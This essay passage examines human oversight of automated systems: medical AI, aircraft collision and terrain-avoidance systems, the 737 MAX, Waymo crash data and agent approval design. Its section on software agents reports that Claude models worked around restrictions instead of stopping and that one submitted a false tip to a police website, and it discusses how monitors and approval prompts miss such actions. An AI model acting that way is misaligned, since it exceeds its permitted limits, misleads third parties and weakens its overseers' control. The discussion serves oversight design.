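It's a reasonable hypothesis, though the comment includes no measurement of how often doctors do this. Catching some false facts wouldn't require a doctor. The commenter mentions a record of a patient who was both pregnant and due for prostate screening. A simple rule could flag that contradiction, just as laboratory software flags impossible blood results. The old mistaken diagnosis is harder to catch because nothing in the record contradicts it.

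Emanuel and Baker-Butler have the better evidence on whether AI can question patients effectively. Wachter has the stronger argument about what the studies have tested, since in all of them someone had prepared the case, written part of the record or stayed in charge of the patient. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest, because Wachter expects AI eventually to learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary of the problem, a skill that many doctors until recently thought would remain human.

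Much of the remaining disagreement is about what physicians do besides diagnose. Wachter compares physicians to doormen, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Their reply works only if keeping the physician causes net harm, which the consultation studies have not yet shown in practice.

### Better process and better outcomes

Even if an AI asked better questions and made better recommendations than a physician, its patients might be no healthier because, as Ranji points out, better processes do not always lead to better outcomes. Some processes reliably improve outcomes, but hospitals have adopted others as measures of quality on weak evidence.

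In the randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, a language model improved primary care clinicians' documentation but did not reduce how often treatment failed. One possible reason is that the model improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did. Another is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. Others may not be able to get or afford the recommended drug. These problems would all remain if the AI worked alone, though it is also possible that the model would have done better without the clinicians.

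Some of the evidence against physicians also measures process rather than harm. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that between 15 and 35 per cent of older Americans living outside institutions receive drugs classed as inappropriate for their age on a standard list. An AI that followed the list would score better, but how many patients it would spare from harm depends on how often those prescriptions cause any. Their case is stronger where harm has been measured. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States.

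Imaging trials also differ in how closely their measures reflect patient outcomes. In two randomised colonoscopy trials that Sánchez describes, doctors using software found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it, and in 29.1 per cent compared with 20.3. In the first trial, the gain was concentrated in small growths. Neither trial measured how many people later developed bowel cancer. MASAI also counted interval cancers, which are closer to what patients care about than the number of cancers found at screening.

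A trial of the central comparison, diagnosis with and without a clinician, may be impractical. In PRAIM, radiologists who read the scans tagged as normal found about 0.8 additional cancers for every 10,000 women in the AI group. If each of those cancers would otherwise have become an interval cancer, a trial with the usual statistical standards would need roughly four million women in each group to detect the difference. Programmes that stop having radiologists read low-risk mammograms will probably have to do so without such a trial, then check their records for missed cancers for years afterwards.

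## Driving, flight and software agents without a human check

A human check on a system that acts can work only if a person notices the error, understands it and responds, and the response takes effect, before the harm occurs. A mammogram can wait for a second reader, and a screening programme can search its records for missed cancers years later, but there is no such time when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain. If the whole process takes 12 seconds and the harm is 10 seconds away, the catch rate is zero, however skilled the person is. The spoil rate can still be high, because a hurried person can override a correct action. Aviation now has several of the automatic responses that Bainbridge recommended for such cases.

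### How TCAS gives instructions

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backstop for when they fail. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a 2002 collision, explains how it works. Each aircraft carries a unit that sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The unit uses the replies to calculate where each one is, how fast it is approaching and how soon it will be at its closest.

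Above 20,000 feet, the unit announces "traffic" when that point is 48 seconds away. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Within five seconds, the pilots should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, without asking the controller. The unit keeps recalculating and can change the instruction to a faster climb or descent, or reverse it.

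The designers wanted TCAS to work even if everything on the ground had failed, so it doesn't use ground radar. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so this is not strictly a case of AI acting alone. But the procedure gives them no time to judge whether the instruction is right.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots collided near Lake Constance after converging at 36,000 feet. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that one controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic and had to keep moving to a second screen to guide a late arrival into another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in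 Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their radar about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
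| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is ahead on their right. It is on their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One pilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a command to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

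The Tupolev crew had overridden a correct TCAS instruction. The BFU cites simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which the aircraft passed safely when both crews followed their first TCAS instructions. The controller's plan might also have worked. At the collision, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's original height, so the Boeing would have passed above it by staying level. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS.

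Pilots therefore needed a fixed rule about which source to obey, regardless of which was more accurate on average. TCAS was the better choice because it recalculated every second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and because it gave both aircraft coordinated instructions. The controller could not see those instructions because the automatic link for sending them to the ground was not yet in service.

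The crews had no such rule. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory over a conflicting clearance. International procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority". Investigators found that both crews had followed their training.

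In March 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted amendments that took effect on 27 November. It used them to stress that pilots should follow a resolution advisory and should not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, which in effect removed the human check on this one decision.

An automatic system that depends on people to carry out its instructions needs to detect when they don't. That night, TCAS kept instructing the Boeing to descend faster even though the Tupolev was also descending. Engineers had already developed a modification that, in Eurocontrol's simulation, would have reversed the Boeing's instruction in time. A version of TCAS published in 2008 allowed more of these reversals.

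A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, and its crew made the mistake worse by obeying the controller instead of TCAS. According to the FAA, both crews could see each other and avoided a collision by swerving at the last moment, which seriously injured nine people on the 747.

Investigators can't tell from accidents how often an override does harm, because a crew that rightly ignored a bad advisory would have landed normally, leaving no crash to investigate. The argument for the rule rests more on how TCAS works than on a count of good and bad overrides.

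### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Unlike TCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) does not need a conscious pilot. It compares a fighter's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

Fighter pilots often crash working aircraft. They may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and an automatic ground collision avoidance system can prevent 98 per cent of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 deaths.

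Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16. No instruction could have helped an unconscious pilot. The F-35 has used the technology since 2019.

A list of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary activations, so it can't provide a catch rate or a spoil rate. But the saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot could not plausibly have pulled up.

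An unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft in formation. Air Combat Command required the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting until the last moment reduces unnecessary activations, because a pilot diving towards the ground with five seconds to spare may well intend to pull up, while one with no time left has almost certainly made a mistake or passed out. The delay also leaves a smaller safety margin. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override the system.

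With Auto-GCAS, the machine checks the person, which reverses the usual arrangement. Its record is good evidence that software can be trusted with a narrow emergency action, but doesn't show whether software could fly the rest of the mission.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that could move the controls by itself, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to two crashes. Boeing had added MCAS to help prevent stalls, which happen when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, but MCAS used only one vane on any one flight. If that vane showed a steep angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

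On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the vane in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots used a switch on the control column to bring it back up. MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later because the reading was still high. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Each activation could move the tail a long way, and after several activations the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. The two crashes killed 346 people.

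MCAS could not detect its error because a false high reading from one vane looks exactly like a true one. On the Lion Air flight the two vanes differed by about 20 degrees, which would have exposed the fault, but MCAS didn't compare them. Two vanes can't show which one is wrong, but the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS, so the software could have switched itself off whenever they disagreed.

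The redesigned software compares both vanes and stops if they differ too much. It acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and it never moves the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the column. Any one of these changes might have saved both flights.

The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the power to the tail motor. A different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed and, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

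People therefore stopped the error on only one of the three flights, and there was confusion on all three. Kahn and colleagues report that Boeing had not explained the software well to pilots, and that pilots responded differently from how Boeing had assumed when it classified the danger. Because the safety analysis assumed a human check, it understated the danger of a false reading. This is a reason not to rely on people to compensate for poor self-monitoring, but not a reason to remove them, since the crew who landed safely were the only check that worked.

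### Taking over in a hurry

Better self-monitoring alone would not have prevented the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice made the aircraft's speed measurements inconsistent, and the autopilot turned itself off. The system had correctly detected that its data was unreliable, but it handed control in mid-flight to pilots who were not ready for it. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the crew's reactions stalled the aircraft, and a rush of warnings made it very hard to understand what was happening, even though the alarm system had detected the stall and alerted them to it.

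MCAS should have switched itself off, which would have left the pilots in control of the aircraft. The Air France autopilot had no equally safe way to switch off, because when an autopilot disconnects, somebody must fly the aircraft at once, and pilots who rarely fly by hand may be out of practice.

The American Patriot missile defence system illustrates how time pressure affects people who have to approve an action. In 2003, Army crews operating the system in Iraq fired on friendly aircraft, killing three people. In some of these incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so, even though the system had misidentified the target. Army guidance favoured the automatic mode for speed, and critics described the training as rote drills.

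The Navy took the opposite approach with its AEGIS system and expected trained sailors to make the decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, already fighting Iranian boats, shot down a civilian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Unlike the Patriot operators, who failed to correct their system's error, the crew introduced the error themselves. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but they reported a military aircraft descending.

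More time would probably have helped in both cases. An aircraft that doesn't answer a radio call may be hostile or may have a broken radio, and checking takes minutes that a crew under attack may not have. A person who must confirm a target in seconds has little to go on except the system's own display, so confirmation adds little independent evidence. Wrongly deciding to wait can also kill people in these cases, so abstaining is dangerous in a way that it wasn't for MCAS.

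### Waymo's crash record

Driving has by far the best statistics of any operational task that AI performs alone. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on surface streets in those areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. It does not make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

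The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

| Crash type and source | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
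|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59 to 75% |

The expected numbers follow from the published percentages and crash counts. The intervals are simple Poisson intervals, which allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rate as exact. The true uncertainty is larger, especially because it is unclear how many human crashes go unreported.

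The two sources agree well on injuries, for which IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent. Reductions in police-reportable crashes varied more between cities, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier studies by Waymo's researchers that also found improvements. One found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the other, over 56.7 million miles, found the biggest improvement at intersections.

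The improvement at intersections was still large in the latest data. Waymo had 15 injury crashes there, compared with 404 expected. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo's software has less control over a rear-end crash when the other car is behind and fails to stop.

This is very strong evidence that AI alone drives more safely than people alone in the places where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results also cover only one company. Others don't publish how far their cars drive without a person, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

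The comparison does not show whether a person behind the wheel would make Waymo's cars safer or more dangerous. That would require crash rates for the same software with and without a supervisor on similar roads. IIHS identified 25 police-reportable crashes in supervised Waymo cars but did not have the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo uses supervisors in testing to gather evidence before it relies on AI alone. In July 2026, it had specialists in its new Hyundai cars as they drove themselves, while it prepared to remove the specialists in four new cities.

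Waymo's post *Fleet Response* (2024) explains that a car can request help from a remote employee in a confusing situation, such as a blocked road. The employee can answer a question or suggest a route, but the car's software keeps driving. This help is useful when the car can stop and wait. It would not prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps out a second before impact, so the crash reductions at intersections must come mainly from the software.

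Emanuel and Baker-Butler also use driving as an example, claiming 70 per cent more deaths with human drivers. Neither Waymo's headline results nor the IIHS study supports that figure. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and its three crashes in that category are too few for a separate estimate of deaths. The closest number is the 68 per cent reduction in the IIHS study, but it covers crashes of all severities. A reduction of that size also means that people had about three times as many crashes as Waymo, or roughly 210 per cent more. The argument would be stronger if it used the injury figures, which are larger and rest on much more data.

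### Supervising a car that drives itself

Most drivers who use automation have systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, which steer and control the speed but require the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warns that supervising them is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much.

In a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Shortly before the crash, Tesla's then president had tested the system and written that it was so comfortable he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The American road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.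 It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and added more prominent alerts and extra checks through a software update. The regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later. An alert can make drivers look up or touch the wheel, but it can't ensure they understand the traffic ahead.

These investigations show how the human check fails. Drivers can see the evidence through the windscreen and have the authority to brake, but they have stopped paying attention because the car usually does well without them. The investigations don't show that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, since they count crashes but not miles driven.

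A study of insurance claims provides a rough comparison between AI alone and people with technical help. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population, and 90 per cent fewer than people in the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. They had 88 and 86 per cent fewer property damage claims, respectively.

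Assistance therefore closed only a small part of the gap. But many of those cars would have had features such as automatic braking, which help a person who is driving, and the study did not look separately at drivers who were supervising automated steering. The study also compared Waymo with much weaker automation, so the result can't show what an attentive supervisor would add to Waymo's software.

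### Should people still drive?

In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for other people than human drivers are. Choosing to drive would then expose others to a risk that the driver could easily avoid, which they say is also what is wrong with driving drunk. In their view, a human driver would be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. They also argue that selling a driverless car is unethical while it is more dangerous to others than a human driver.

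They also reject the compromise of having ordinary people supervise the automation, because they expect that arrangement to be dangerous in real traffic. Tesla's record somewhat supports this concern, and Waymo's record makes their main premise much more plausible than it was in 2017.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a good driver may crash less often than average. But to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, a driver would need a rate below one-fifth of the average, including crashes caused by others. Some drivers may achieve that, although one person rarely drives enough miles to prove it.

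Another reply is that human driving could become safer without a ban. In *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers* (2020), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that technology could make human driving more like robotic driving. A car might limit its own speed, for example, or not start for a drunk driver. The person would keep driving while the machine prevented some of the worst errors, much as Auto-GCAS does for fighter pilots. If these limits brought the risk close to that of a driverless car, the case for a ban would be weak.

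Sparrow and Howard's argument also applies only where people have a real alternative. A driverless taxi in Phoenix doesn't help a farmer in Montana get to town. Even in Phoenix, some people value driving for its own sake, and societies accept some risk from activities people value. But enjoyment doesn't excuse drunk driving, and this defense of human driving becomes less convincing as the avoidable risk to others grows.

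If the argument succeeds, it shows that people should not control the car from moment to moment, but it leaves open who should set the safety standard, decide where the cars may operate and withdraw a faulty update.

### Agents on real websites

The systems discussed so far have narrow tasks, and their worst errors are easy to recognise. A general-purpose software agent may browse websites, fill in forms, send messages and edit files, so its errors can look like ordinary work.

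On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

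In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm, but two months passed before Anthropic found and reported it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The action itself would not have set off a simple alarm, because a police website invites people to submit tips and the form worked. To detect the error, a monitor would have had to determine that the website was real, that nobody had authorised the submission and that the information was false. A monitor that checked only whether the agent had completed its steps could have recorded a success.

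Anthropic had already found other incidents in cyber security tests. It reports that they involved three models and that the earliest dated from April. On 23 July it began reviewing the transcripts, which record what the models did, and stopped all its cyber tests. The incidents show that a complete record is of little use until a person or another program reads it with the right question in mind. The tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses when it releases a model, so they aren't evidence of how well that monitoring works.

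A person watching in real time might not have done better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can properly review them. Many agents ask the user to approve certain steps, but users who constantly see these requests stop paying attention. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

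Suppose an agent takes one harmful action in every 10,000 and asks for approval before every action. At five seconds per request, a person would spend about 14 hours approving harmless actions for each harmful one. Few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If the agent asked only before actions that affect the outside world and are hard to undo, and one action in 50 was of this kind, the approvals would take about 17 minutes. The person could catch the harmful action only if the agent classified it correctly, so a separate program should decide which actions need approval.

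Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate pauses at important points and designing the interface around what the overseer needs to understand. They worry more that people will lose the necessary skills as agents take over the work. The recommendation fits the police tip well, but it wouldn't help with an agent that reaches the same result by an unexpected route, such as by sending an email instead of using the form.

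Some protections don't require anyone to recognise the error. An agent in a test environment with no internet connection can't send a tip to the police, whatever it intends or believes. Anthropic's suspension of live access works this way. It also prevents tests that need real websites, and a company can't use it for an agent that books flights or answers customers.

### Speed, clarity, reversibility and independence

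| System | Time for a person to act | How clear an error is | Whether anyone can undo it | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | About 35 seconds | Clear | Not after a collision | Transponder signals, separate from ground radar |
| Auto-GCAS | Almost none | Clear | Not after a crash | Terrain map, separate from the pilot's senses |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Minutes, with growing danger | Confusing to the crew | At first, by cutting the power | A second vane, which the software ignored |
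| Waymo | Often a second or two | Usually clear | Not after an injury | Several kinds of sensor on the same car |
| Agent on a website | As long as the designers allow | Often depends on permission | Sometimes | Transcripts and the website's own records |

Speed is a strong reason to let a machine act without approval, but it does not make the machine reliable. MCAS acted faster than a person could have, but on worse information than the pilots had. The case for giving authority to TCAS and Auto-GCAS is stronger because they use evidence that does not come from the person they are correcting. They also look for the risk of collision, a simple physical danger that designers can define precisely.

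More sensors help only to the extent that they fail independently. A car's cameras, radar and laser scanner have different weaknesses, but the same software interprets all their data, and correlated errors can remain at that stage. Crash rates over hundreds of millions of miles are therefore better evidence of Waymo's safety than the number of sensors on its cars.

An action that nobody can undo deserves more checking, provided that waiting is safe. Software agents differ most from aircraft in that they can usually wait. A resolution advisory would be useless if it were held five minutes for approval, but the police form would have worked just as well the next day. Designers can therefore usually slow an agent down before the few actions that matter most. An exception is an agent that defends a network against an attack in progress, because it may have to isolate a computer before anyone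 has read the alert. For that job, an automatic response that a person can reverse later, such as disconnecting the computer without deleting anything on it, is safer than either full authority or approval in advance.

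## Reasons for human control other than catching errors

Suppose the first four premises of the argument for AI alone are true, and that in 10,000 cases AI alone makes 100 errors and the best hybrid makes 150, all equally serious. Keeping the human check then results in 50 more errors. Anyone who defends the check has to name a benefit that is worth those 50 errors and that a hospital couldn't get in some other way with fewer extra errors.

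Some writers doubt that human control has any benefit beyond catching errors. Aeon's *Who should decide the role of AI in the future of medicine?* argues that if the purpose of medicine is patient care, what matters is who or what gives the safest, most reliable and most equitable care, not "who holds the stethoscope". *Beyond the Exam*, an article from Becker's Hospital Review, argues instead that some clinical decisions must stay with people however capable AI becomes, because AI can't be held accountable as a physician can, even if it performs like one.

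### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and lawyers worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which an automated system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The concern grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which might do things that would be war crimes if a soldier did them. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" intended to close the gap.

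The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a hospital cares far more about missed bleeds than about false alarms, but its head-scan software minimises the total number of errors. The software may be very accurate, but it fails the tracking condition because it counts both kinds of error equally.

The tracing condition requires at least one designer or user of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows the software's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its effects could meet the condition, but a clerk who signs whatever the screen shows could not.

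Neither condition requires anyone to review individual outputs. A TCAS instruction to climb meets both fairly well, because it responds to the danger of collision and because identifiable engineers and regulators decided that pilots should obey it. Australia's Robodebt notices met neither condition, although employees formally reviewed them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because the person may lack the information, the options or the psychological capacity to control anything.

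People often use the term "meaningful human control" loosely. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 health-related publications that mention it and found that many never explain it. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for it. Publications that said who should exercise control usually named clinicians, but they most often gave designers the job of making it possible.

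### The case against full automation in medicine

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that responsibility must stay "tethered to humans". In their view, a moral agent needs the capacity to decide and an awareness of its decisions as its own. They think AI systems lack this awareness, so blaming one would achieve nothing. People can suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system to prevent more harm, but the duties belong to those who design, make, sell and use it.

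One paper examines four arguments against full automation in medicine. It drops the argument from accuracy because some systems already seem at least as accurate as professionals. It also drops the argument from creativity because AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, made a move nobody expected. It keeps the arguments from security and opacity.

The security argument for human control is that an attacker can reverse the software's diagnosis by altering a few pixels in a scan, too few for a person to notice, while a radiologist would probably read the altered scan correctly. This is a real advantage of human checks, but it comes from catching errors, and an accurate estimate of the software's error rate would already include the risk of attack.

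The opacity argument is that patients have a right to an explanation before they consent to treatment, and a doctor can't explain a diagnosis if nobody knows how the software reached it. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) reply that doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand, such as aspirin. They suggest that relying on an opaque tool can be justifiable if it leads to good results and fits the patient's values. Verdicchio and Perin anticipate this kind of reply, arguing that with an ordinary treatment a doctor can at least share the available evidence and guide the patient through the options, while opaque software replaces the doctor's reasoning.

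The reply seems good enough for a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Such a patient mostly needs to know the risks of the operation and how likely the diagnosis is to be right, and a well-tested program can give a better idea of that likelihood than a doctor's account of their own reasoning. Explanations matter more to a patient who wants to dispute the diagnosis.

### Who else could answer for the outcome

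If people must bear responsibility, someone other than a reviewer could bear it. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore already accepts liability for the product's diagnoses of diabetic eye disease. In the proposal by Muyskens and colleagues, a surgeon sees the patient after the software has analyzed the spine scan, and the surgeon is responsible for the decision to operate.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that borrows from medieval English law on dogs. The scheme classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, and its owner, the hospital, can be liable when it does harm. A chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 is closer to a Pomeranian. It told business owners they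 could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but under the scheme the city would have to correct it and compensate anyone harmed.

This works less well when nobody can reconstruct what happened. Weinstock's example is an agent that divides a task among thousands of specialised subagents. Making the owner pay regardless of fault would still compensate the victim, but the owner wouldn't learn what to fix. Better records would help with that, but having a person approve the final result would not.

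When a decision made by software alone harms a patient, the institution can pay compensation, explain its choice of system and change it, but it can't offer a person who considered the patient's case before the harm occurred. Some patients will feel that as a loss. Still, few people are troubled that software alone releases nearly all the blood results at some hospitals, so it is doubtful that every medical decision needs such a person.

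### Responsibility or only blame?

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for letting an error through if the reviewer had the time, evidence and authority to stop it, but many reviewers lack at least one of these. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, asking whether it is fair that a physician who learned to trust an AI after it was right 20 times in a row is left "holding the bag" when it goes wrong and the patient sues.

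The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator with little real control a "moral crumple zone". Such an operator can absorb blame and so protect the company and its technology, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

Verdicchio and Perin offer a fairer rule, the principle of confidence, which already applies to surgical teams and drivers. Each participant may assume that the others are doing their part properly until there are clear signs otherwise. A doctor could therefore rely on certified software but would have a duty to contradict it if, for instance, someone was using it for a purpose it wasn't certified for, or the doctor had concrete and serious doubts about the output.

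The rule protects doctors from blame for errors they had no reason to suspect. But as Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge, a doctor often has to examine an output before any sign of error becomes visible. If the duty covers only the signs a doctor happens to notice, doctors can avoid blame by not looking, but if it also covers signs that a careful examination would have revealed, they still have to check every output.

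Employers can also make it risky to disagree with an automated system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software for predicting reoffending was reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. The paper also describes American doctors who prescribe against the advice of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from opioids and similar drugs. The system can flag these doctors as overprescribers, which may put their licences at risk.

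A person who merely approves outputs therefore carries blame without much responsibility. To have real responsibility, that person would need time to examine the case, evidence besides the system's answer, and protection when they disagree in good faith. This costs money, and in the supposed case it would still lead to 50 more errors than AI alone. If the aim is only to have someone who can answer for the decisions, a named official who chose the system, knows its record and can withdraw it is a better candidate than a reviewer who sees each output for a few seconds.

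### Is deference itself a wrong?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that some deference to machines wrongs the person who defers, regardless of its effect on the error rate. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people don't look at evidence that contradicts the system, which is a kind of negligence. In the strong form, they look at that evidence and follow the system anyway.

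People sometimes behave in the second way. In a game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, players predicted whether a stranger would cooperate and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated anyway, but 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

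They give three reasons for thinking that strong automation bias undermines a person's autonomy. A radiologist who is confident that a nodule looks malignant, but discharges the patient because the software calls it benign, acts against their own belief. Someone whose trust in a system never falls, however many errors they see it make, isn't properly using their ability to revise beliefs. And a workplace that makes people justify every disagreement with a system can slowly teach them to stop seeing themselves as competent to decide.

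Jovchevski and colleagues also think this kind of deference fails the people affected. One argument for human control of autonomous weapons is that a decision to kill should come from someone who can appreciate the value of a life. If a person is in the loop for that reason, the fact that the system is usually right does not adequately justify ignoring evidence about a particular case. They conclude that an error caused by such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a system to which people had openly delegated the decision.

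It isn't always clear which acts of deference count as biased. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times, and only the 38 count as automation bias. But the experts couldn't know in advance whether switching would help, so the classification relies on hindsight. The same paper's example of a loan officer is better because the officer has a specific reason for doubt before deciding. The officer knows that a scoring system has little data on people with irregular incomes, but follows it anyway when assessing one of them.

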